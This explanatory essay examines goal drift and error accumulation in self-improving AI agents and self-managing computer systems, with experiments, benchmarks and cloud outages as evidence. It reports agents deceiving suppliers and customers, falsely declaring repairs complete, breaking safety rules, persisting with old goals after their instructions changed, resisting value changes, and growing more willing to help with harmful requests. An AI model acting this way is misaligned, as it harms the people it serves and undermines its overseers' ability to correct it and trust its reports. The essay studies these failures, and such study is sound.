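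Suppose each self-directed copy leaves 2 copies in an ordinary generation and each aligned copy leaves 1.8. Every tenth generation, a general failure occurs, after which people restore all the aligned copies but only a tenth of the self-directed ones. Over ten generations, the aligned lineage grows faster, by an average factor of 1.8^0.9, or about 1.70 per generation, compared with 2^0.9 × 0.1^0.1, or about 1.48, for the self-directed lineage. A lineage with nine aligned copies in ten grows very slightly faster still, which fits Lo and Zhao's finding that selection can favour a mixture.

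If the self-directed copies could fully restore themselves, their growth factor would be about 1.87, and they would win. Lo and Zhao find that when self-repair exceeds a certain level relative to what people can provide, selection favours systems with no alignment at all, even if people always reward the right systems. In their model, self-repair therefore removes one of the pressures that would keep a system helpful. They also find that alignment established by human control can erode once that control ends. These results come from a model that leaves out any effort by the AI systems to preserve their own goals.

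### Substrate-needs convergence

A more sweeping argument holds that no fully self-sufficient AI could keep goals that are compatible with human life. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes the theory, which takes its name from the claim that machines would gradually come to serve the needs of the material they consist of. Forrest Landry devised the argument, and Remmelt Ellen, who publishes under his first name, has explained it in posts such as *The Control Problem*. A summary that Ellen helped to edit, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets it out in nine steps:

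1. No system can completely sense, model or control its surroundings. This is true, since sensors are noisy and every model simplifies.
2. Machinery that changes itself will have effects it cannot foresee. For a large system acting in the physical world this is very likely, though many of the effects may be harmless.
3. Some of these effects will make parts of the system more inclined to grow than it intended. Over a long enough time this is plausible, but a part can spread only if something copies it or it can copy itself.
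4. Selection favours the parts that grow over the parts that serve the original goals. This holds if nothing else determines which parts multiply. A well-run system might copy the parts that do their jobs.
5. Preserving the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system could possibly have. The summary does not try to prove this.
6. Goals that don't serve the parts' own needs gradually give way to goals that do. This would follow if selection never stopped and control failed.
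7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs. Chipmaking uses temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, but factories contain them. Machines that expanded without limit would threaten people mainly by taking land and energy, which they might also find away from Earth.
8. Self-sustaining machines would have a competitive advantage over living things. No such machines exist yet, while some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour. Better technology could change this.
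9. The AI will therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever its original goals. This would follow if everything above it were true, but the summary doesn't estimate how long it would take.

Several people in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* agree that the argument depends on the claim about control in step 5. One objects that engineers keep complicated systems running with very few failures, using backups and spare capacity to cancel small errors before they build up. Defenders reply that backups work well in aircraft because the software isn't constantly changing. They add that a Boeing airliner lost a door panel in flight even after two earlier disasters led to tighter controls. The Boeing failure is good evidence that controls can fail, but an AI could have accidents without losing its goals.

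Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, argues that control works only through a system's computations, whereas evolution works through every physical interaction between the system's parts and their surroundings. That difference is real, but the system doesn't need to foresee every variant if it removes variants faster than they spread. Suppose some variants grow 1 per cent faster than normal copies each generation, and the system finds and deletes 2 per cent of them. Their share then changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, so it shrinks. If one normal copy in a million turns into such a variant each generation, the variants level off at about one in 10,000.

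The calculation assumes that the variants don't become better at hiding, but selection could favour those that escape detection, as it favours bacteria that survive antibiotics. In Lo and Zhao's model, strong penalties based on imperfect checks can similarly favour systems that only appear to comply. The calculation therefore disproves the claim that control must always fail, but doesn't show that it would succeed.

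The summary compares the variants to cancer cells, a few of which escape the immune system. Greater size doesn't necessarily make this problem worse. A large whale has roughly a thousand times as many cells as a person, but whales don't seem to get cancer a thousand times as often. But whales evolved their defences against cancer through selection among whole animals, while a single AI with no competitors would have to design its own.

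One coordinated system could also stop most variants from arising by controlling all the available computers and running only exact copies of approved programs. Selection would then have few variants to act on. But self-improvement also requires variation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, needed a varied collection of agents to find its best one. The coordinated system would have to let abilities vary while holding goals fixed, and nobody yet knows how to separate the two in a trained network.

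### Stock traders under pressure

Experiments on goal drift are more modest than these theories. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available stocks served one goal at the expense of the other. The model then received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never instructed it to switch.

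The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that a model invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. Models given only a plain statement of the goal drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Instructions to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other greatly reduced the drift.

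In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. In 240 runs with up to 64 steps of profit-seeking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always resumed buying the right stocks, but it sometimes failed to sell all the wrong ones. The other models were also worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

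To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone didn't explain it. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in the record of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

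Newer models do better on the original test but can pick up drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to late 2025 in the simulation. Under pressure alone, all except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and could see its full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across all the stock-trading tests of this kind. In a simulated emergency room, where the choices were simpler, most models recovered.

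Successors in a self-improving system often learn from their predecessors' records, so a sound model could adopt a bad goal simply by reading how an earlier one had behaved. Too much persistence was also a problem. When Menon and colleagues rewrote the models' instructions halfway through to give them the opposite goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one.

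Both experiments tested goals given in written instructions, whereas a model's deeper tendencies come from training. Arike and colleagues point to separate work from 2024 in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. This is some evidence that Omohundro's prediction applies to trained networks.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

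Other experiments let the agents change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that improve by retraining themselves, saving memories, building tools or reorganising their work. They mostly measured safety, such as how often an agent refuses a harmful request. Safety is related to an agent's goals but isn't the same thing.

One coding agent worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests was 99.4 per cent before this and fell to 54.4 per cent when it could read its notes. The underlying model hadn't changed, so the notes must have caused the drop. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9 per cent.

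Another agent handled customer service and saved its past cases, and the researchers tested it every ten rounds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that such a memory can cause harm because the agent stores interactions that got good feedback and retrieves them when a similar request comes up. The agent behaved well until about round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

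Retraining reduced safety more slowly. Small models that invented coding problems and trained on solving them became gradually less safe over 200 training steps, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one such model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original score. In a fourth test, an agent changed its workflow to write three answers and choose the best. Its refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent because the selection step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones.

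These agents were improving at tasks whose scores didn't measure safety, and nothing in the process protected it. The results show that improvement can damage good behaviour as a side effect, but an agent that checked each change for such damage might not fail in the same way.

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that no society of AI agents can keep evolving, stay completely isolated and remain safe at the same time. They use a theorem from information theory, which implies that an isolated system's information about human standards of safety cannot increase from one generation to the next. But under the theorem, this information could stay the same, as it would if the system copied itself exactly.

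They add that rare but important behaviour can disappear, as in model collapse, because agents learn from only a limited sample of their own output. If a behaviour appears in one output in 10,000 and each generation trains on 1,000 outputs, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Here too, keeping the original examples in the training data could prevent the loss without new help from people.

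### What short runs show about many generations

A perfect record in a short experiment doesn't guarantee that a goal will survive many generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs. If the runs were independent and equally difficult, that record would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent per run. A self-modifying system with that chance of losing its goal in each generation, and no way to recover it, would have less than a 3 per cent chance of still having it after 300 generations.

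To show with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 generations in a row without drift. They could get that many only from small systems that can be retrained quickly, and these may not behave like large ones. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from one generation to the next, but the customer service agent looked stable for 50 rounds before a single refund changed its behaviour.

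## How errors build up over long runs and how redundancy corrects them

Small risks add up within one long task just as they do over many generations. If every step must go right and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the task succeeds 90 per cent of the time with 10 steps, 37 per cent with 100, and about 0.004 per cent with 1,000. Yet ordinary computers run for years, and living cells have been copying DNA for more than three billion years, because they correct errors along the way.

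### The half-life of an AI agent

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. This length is in human working time, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually work several times faster than people.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose task length is measured by the time a human would need, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent horizon, its chance of success on a task of length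 t is 2^(−t/h). An agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-day tasks.

The formula also gives the task length for other success rates. The 99 per cent horizon is about 1/69 of the 50 per cent horizon. Anthropic reports that METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. At 16 hours, the model would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update, published in November by Kinniment and colleagues, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. If that week is 40 hours, the 99 per cent horizon is about 35 minutes and the 99.9 per cent horizon is about three and a half minutes. The chance of completing a working year of 50 such weeks without a failure would be less than one in a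 quadrillion.

Agents' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, agents would reach 99 per cent success on week-long tasks about 22 months after they reached 50 per cent. Getting from 99 to 99.9 per cent would take another year, as would each similar step after that, and the success rate would never reach 100 per cent.

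### How far to trust the 35 minutes

The 35-minute figure is a calculation, and nobody has measured it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If a bug made one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99 per cent.

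The 50 per cent horizons are uncertain too. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval alone would put the 99 per cent horizon anywhere between 5 and 57 minutes. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. METR (2026) also found that other reasonable curves lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The growth trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

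The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, whereas a constant failure rate per minute implies about 15 times as many failures on the longer ones. The constant-rate formula is therefore least trustworthy in the range where it places today's 99 per cent horizon.

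Everyday work seems to be much harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. If the failure rate is constant, 80 per cent success on 16-minute tasks means 99 per cent success on tasks of about 43 seconds.

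### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord noticed from the start that people did not fit his model. They completed about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate predicts that they would complete about 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent. One explanation is that people notice their mistakes and fix them.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. Later analyses found that it falls during a task for AI agents, though less sharply than for people, and in 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". A more flexible formula gives the chance of success as 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the chance of success is 50%. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes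 on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits by Hamilton that put k at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

| k | Longest task with 99% success | Success on a 40-hour task | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 minutes | 50% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 22 minutes | 50% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 2 minutes | 50% | 20% |

A falling hazard rate makes very long tasks less hopeless, but high reliability becomes even harder to reach.

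Zhao shows that these fits can't reveal what happens within a task. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest, with a constant hazard rate within each task. Its overall success rate falls from 100 per cent to 47 per cent after 10 hours, but only to 44 per cent after 20. The agent seems to become more reliable only because it has already failed almost all the hard tasks. Even a hazard rate that rises during every task could produce the curves METR sees.

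To test for errors within a single task, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps began a 48-step chain, it got all 24 right in only 573. It did much worse on the second half of the longer chain than on the first. In a follow-up, most of the drop in accuracy on the early steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and hardly any from the request for more answers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, also dropped by about 31 percentage points on the first 48 steps when the chain grew to 96.

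A long task may be harder than the same steps done as several short ones. This result comes from small models on an artificial task and may not carry over to GPT-6 Astra writing software. But whether the hazard rate rises or falls, an agent that never corrects its mistakes will almost certainly fail if the task is long enough.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann showed how redundancy can correct errors. In the simplest case, three units do the same job and the system takes the majority answer. If each unit errs independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, so an error rate of 1 per cent falls to about 0.03 per cent.

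The voting unit can also fail, and the final answer can't be more reliable than the last vote. Von Neumann showed that repeated three-way votes can still limit errors if each voting unit is wrong less than a sixth of the time. Above that rate, the votes add errors faster than they remove them.

Suppose a machine stores several copies of one yes-or-no value. At every stage, each copy takes the majority value and then has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping. The chance that the majority still holds the original value depends strongly on the number of copies.

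| Copies | After 100 stages | After 10,000 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 50% |
| 7 | 99.997% | 99.7% |
| 11 | more than 99.99999% | 99.9996% |

Once 50 per cent of the stored bits are wrong, the machine's memory holds no information about the original data. Keeping three copies only delays this, but each extra pair of copies makes the memory last roughly 30 times as long, so a modest amount of hardware can preserve it for a very long time.

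Von Neumann's designs assume that the wiring never fails. The computer scientist Peter Gács dropped that assumption in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (2001). He designed a line of identical simple cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state based on its current state and its neighbours'. Errors can occur in any part of the system at any time. The cells form groups that act as larger cells and repair damage too extensive for single cells to fix, and those groups form larger groups in turn. Gács proved that if the error rate is low enough, an infinite line of these cells can keep its information and compute indefinitely. In a finite line, enough errors will eventually coincide to destroy the information, but adding cells postpones that.

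These theorems refute the claim that any system left to itself must eventually break down from accumulated errors. They apply only to systems that meet three conditions.

- Errors must be rarer than some threshold. In Gács's design it is extremely low.
- Errors must be close to independent. Gács allows some dependence, but the chance of errors at any k chosen places and times must be no more than ε^k, where ε is a small number. If ε is 1 per cent, three particular errors may coincide at most once in a million.
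- What counts as an error must stay fixed. A vote restores whatever most copies hold, so if the original value was wrong, redundancy preserves the mistake.

Redundancy is much less effective when units share errors. Suppose each of three units is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of those errors have a common cause that makes all three wrong at once. A majority vote is then wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as if the errors were independent. Adding more units cannot bring the rate below 0.1 per cent, because the common cause affects them too.

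A system that corrects errors against a fixed standard has trouble improving. If one copy finds a better method and the others don't, a majority vote will remove the improvement as if it were a fault. The system needs some other way to tell improvements from faults, such as an external check.

### Eigen's error threshold

Living things do change, and they keep what works by selection. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error selection can tolerate. Take a genetic sequence of L letters, each of which has a probability u of being miscopied. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L. If the best sequence reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, it survives only if

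σ · (1 − u)^L > 1

If the error rate u is 1 per cent and the best version reproduces ten times as fast as its competitors (σ = 10), the sequence can have at most 229 letters. If it is longer, the best version disappears from the population despite its advantage. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises the limit to about 2,300 letters. Organisms with billions of letters depend on molecular machinery that proofreads and repairs DNA during copying.

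Computers can make and check exact copies reliably, but the threshold still matters for self-improvement because a successor is a deliberately altered copy. If an AI system depends on 500 separate abilities and safeguards, and each revision has a 1 per cent chance of damaging each one, only about one successor in 152 would be intact. If the system could recognise an intact successor, it could produce a few hundred candidates and keep a good one, but this would protect only the abilities and safeguards it tested.

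### Copies that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having different people write the same program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, which programmers at two universities had written separately. Across a million test cases, each version was very reliable, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different people made equivalent mistakes on them.

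Language models share more than those programmers did, including much of their training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, voting will help less as models improve, because more of the remaining mistakes will be ones they all make.

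Repeated runs of a single model are even more alike. Some of METR's tasks take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the task length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao notes that across all of METR's data, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, while independent runs would have done so only about 60 per cent of the time. If an agent had an independent 50 per cent chance on every attempt, and a reliable check picked out any success, ten attempts would solve 99.9 per cent of tasks. GPT-5 would solve only about two thirds, because it fails the remaining third every time.

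Checks between steps can improve reliability more than voting. For the agent with a 40-hour half-life, a 2,000-hour working year divides into about 3,400 pieces of 35 minutes, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure. If a check catches 99 per cent of the failures and the agent redoes those pieces, the chance of a faultless year rises from less than one in a quadrillion to about 71 per cent. If the check catches only half, the chance is about one in 30 million. The calculation assumes that redoing a piece gives a fresh chance of success, which is doubtful for the hardest pieces, given GPT-5's record.

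It also assumes that the work divides into pieces that can each be checked. METR chooses tasks that don't divide easily, such as debugging a complicated system in which every fix reveals a new problem. Some work has no reliable check. For its update, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and human staff scored the results. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5's came close.

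### When one mistake leads to another

Errors can also make later errors in the same run more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then changed how many wrong answers appeared in the record of earlier turns, and found that models were less accurate at a later turn when the record contained more of them.

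Suppose a model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong when its record contains no errors, and each percentage point of errors in the record adds half a point to that rate. The error rate settles at 2 per cent. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, it settles at 10 per cent. If each point adds a full point or more, the error rate keeps rising until most of the work is wrong. A redundant system has the same problem if its copies all read one shared record, because a single mistake can then raise the error rate of every copy.

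Larger models in the study were just as prone to this effect. But models trained to reason at length before answering hardly showed it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one reply. This is good evidence that training can remove one way errors spread. Reasoning models can still do worse on longer chains, as both of Zhao's did.

### AI agents that run a business

Tests in which an agent runs a business for months come closer to self-management. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. Starting with $500, the agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Each job is easy, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with about $840 for a person who tried the task once.

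Every model had runs that failed, which the averages hid. Typically, an agent believed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, sent someone to stock the machine, and then misunderstood what had gone wrong. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. The failures didn't coincide with the models' memory filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

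Newer models are much steadier. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its simulated business going for the year and finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

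Opus 4.6 also promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers to get better prices. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and by that standard these weren't errors. Redundancy would not have removed them, because every copy would have had the same standard.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop selling real goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for about a day insisted that it was a person who could make deliveries in a blue blazer. The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, though people still stocked the shelves.

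Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, and both agreed to requests too readily. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before it made an offer helped more, since its answers were then based on facts that neither agent had produced.

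## Self-managing computer systems in practice

Engineers were trying to make large computer systems run themselves long before AI agents ran shops. In October 2001 IBM warned in a manifesto that such systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. Its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic computing", which he named after the part of the nervous system that controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious thought. IBM reportedly distributed as many as 75,000 copies of the manifesto, according to *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004).

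### Four abilities and one loop

Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, described four things that a system should do for itself:

- Self-configuration: an administrator states the result they want, and the system installs and connects its components to suit.
- Self-optimisation: the system keeps adjusting its settings, of which a large database may have hundreds, to run faster or more cheaply.
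- Self-healing: it detects, diagnoses and repairs faults in its hardware and software.
- Self-protection: it defends itself against attacks, and against failures that spread from one part to another.

In their design, every part of the system, such as a database or a printer, has a manager program that repeatedly monitors the part, analyses the data, plans a response and carries it out. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge, which might include past faults and a map of which parts depend on which.

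Kephart and Chess illustrate this with an accounting system that has just upgraded itself by installing five new modules.

1. Automatic tests monitor the upgrade, and within minutes they find faulty output from three modules. In the article's drawing, an amount of $1,102.98 has turned into $102.98.
2. The system immediately goes back to its old version, so its users keep getting correct accounts.
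3. A diagnostic program analyses the log files and the map of dependencies to work out which of the three modules caused the trouble. If two of them take their figures from the third, for example, the third is the likely culprit.
4. If a known patch fits the diagnosis, the system can plan to install it, execute the plan and test again.
5. Here the module needs new code, so the program sends its findings to a human developer, who repairs it.

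The system recovered by reverting to software that people had already got working, and it still needed a person to fix a new kind of fault. Kephart and Chess also left the choice of goals to people. They warned that self-management would reduce human error overall but greatly magnify any mistake in specifying those goals.

In *Autonomic Computing*, published ten years after the manifesto, Kephart (2011) counted more than 8,000 papers on the subject. Researchers had made good progress with loops that controlled a single database or a cluster of servers, but they still did not understand how several loops interact. For example, one loop might switch off idle servers to save power while another switches servers on whenever responses slow down. Few prototypes combined the four abilities, and work on measuring self-healing had mostly stalled.

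Cloud companies have since made parts of the programme routine. With Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, an engineer can specify that five copies of a program should be running. If one crashes, Kubernetes automatically starts another. This works well when a new copy fixes the problem, but not when every copy has the same bug.

### AI agents that repair live systems

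AI agents can investigate an unfamiliar fault and write new code, so they can attempt the step that Kephart and Chess left to the developer. Several companies already use them. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, describes one agent that cut diagnosis time by 77 per cent over six months. It correctly identified the service 88 per cent of the time and the type of failure 79 per cent. All such reports come from the companies that built the agents, and nobody has independently reproduced the results.

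Public tests are easier to compare. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) put faults into three realistic business applications and gave agents an hour to repair each system while simulated customers kept using it. To pass, an agent had to restore normal service without damaging data or making unauthorised changes, and the repair had to last. The best setup, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of the time.

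The agents often found the right repair and still failed. In 1,638 attempts they carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59 per cent of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog of work was still clearing. In nearly all the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after getting it right. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the average pass rate only from 39 to 44 per cent and more than doubled the cost.

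Incident-Arena gives an agent one broken system at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves agents in charge of a system while about sixty faults arrive over an hour, with around six active at once. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the test removes it. The agents receive a stream of alerts and have to work out which ones belong together, find the cause and repair it in time. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, nearly all of it for grouping alerts and finding causes. A simple set of rules with no AI repaired the most faults in the main runs, at 2.4 per cent.

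Some methods did harm. One, running on the model Kimi K2.5, left customers with about 50 per cent more failed or slow requests than if it had done nothing.

These results understate what agents can do in ordinary conditions. Tian and colleagues deliberately made the load much heavier than in a normal hour and used cheaper models than the best available. One agent handled none of the faults from start to finish in the main runs but 17 per cent when only five faults arrived, although those runs differed in other ways too. Tian and colleagues report that the best agents fix 78.5 per cent of faults on SREGym, a test that presents one fault at a time. But a self-managing system can't control how many faults arrive at once, and the worst outages tend to involve several.

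### How two programs disabled Amazon's database

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began with software meant to keep the system available. The outage affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two kinds of program kept DynamoDB's entries up to date. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic and how much. Three Enactors, working independently in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. Late on 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

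1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then began to apply it. It ran into unusual delays and fell far behind.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, so nothing stopped it.
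4. The second Enactor started its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that was now in use.

This removed every address from the entry, so programs looking for DynamoDB could not find it. The missing plan also left the records in an inconsistent state, which prevented all three Enactors from applying any later plan, even if the Planner wrote a correct one.

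Both Enactors had worked as programmed. Running three of them protected DynamoDB against the loss of one, but not against damage to the records they all shared. Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to other automatic systems.

| Problem began (Pacific time) | What went wrong | How engineers dealt with it |
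|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address entry became empty | Restored the DNS information by hand |
| 2:25 am | The program that manages physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them and overloaded itself | Limited incoming work and restarted some of its machines |
| 6:21 am | A backlog of network settings left new servers without connections | Reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
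| 5:30 am | Health checks failed on working equipment, and automatic failover then took it out of service | Switched off automatic failover |

The second problem kept itself going. Each connection to a server had a time limit, and there were so many servers that connections expired before the program could finish setting them up. The program then added the failed attempts to its queue, which made the delays longer. AWS had no established procedure for this, so the engineers tried several remedies before one worked. The event lasted fourteen and a half hours.

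AWS fixed the last problem by stopping an automatic process that was making things worse. It also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add protections. Kephart had said that engineers did not yet understand interacting loops like these.

The original defect was an ordinary programming error. The outage probably would not have happened if the first Enactor had rechecked its plan's age just before applying it to each address. An AI agent with permission to edit the DNS records might have restored them faster than people did. But the agent would have had to keep running during the outage, and one that relied on DynamoDB would have failed too. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could finish the recovery.

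### A Microsoft outage and other failures in 2026

On 12 November 2026, email and many other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failures to a hidden defect in Windows that made some network servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to those servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, and the servers should have coped with it.

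As servers dropped out, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. This works when a single machine breaks, but if heavy load causes the failure and the remaining machines have the same defect, the extra traffic can make them fail too. *We Now Know What Really Caused Microsoft's Massive November Outage* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that failures spread from one group of servers to others. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a system for containing such failures also failed.

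Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected. He also describes two other cases in which automation failed:

- In February, a clean-up program at the internet company Cloudflare interpreted an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses before engineers stopped it.
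- In October, a cable fault cut the power to a Google data centre in London, and faulty control logic kept the backup generators from starting. *Google Cloud* (2026), a German trade report, adds that the zones that took over the work became overloaded, which prolonged the disruption.

### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the human side of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which studied chemical plants and similar industries. Designers automated whatever they could, so operators were left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when something went badly wrong.

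Automation also makes operators worse at those tasks. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. Bainbridge argues that after months of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. An operator who takes over from the machine also lacks the feel for the plant's current state that comes from controlling it by hand over time. The fault is also likely to be unusual, so handling it takes more skill than normal.

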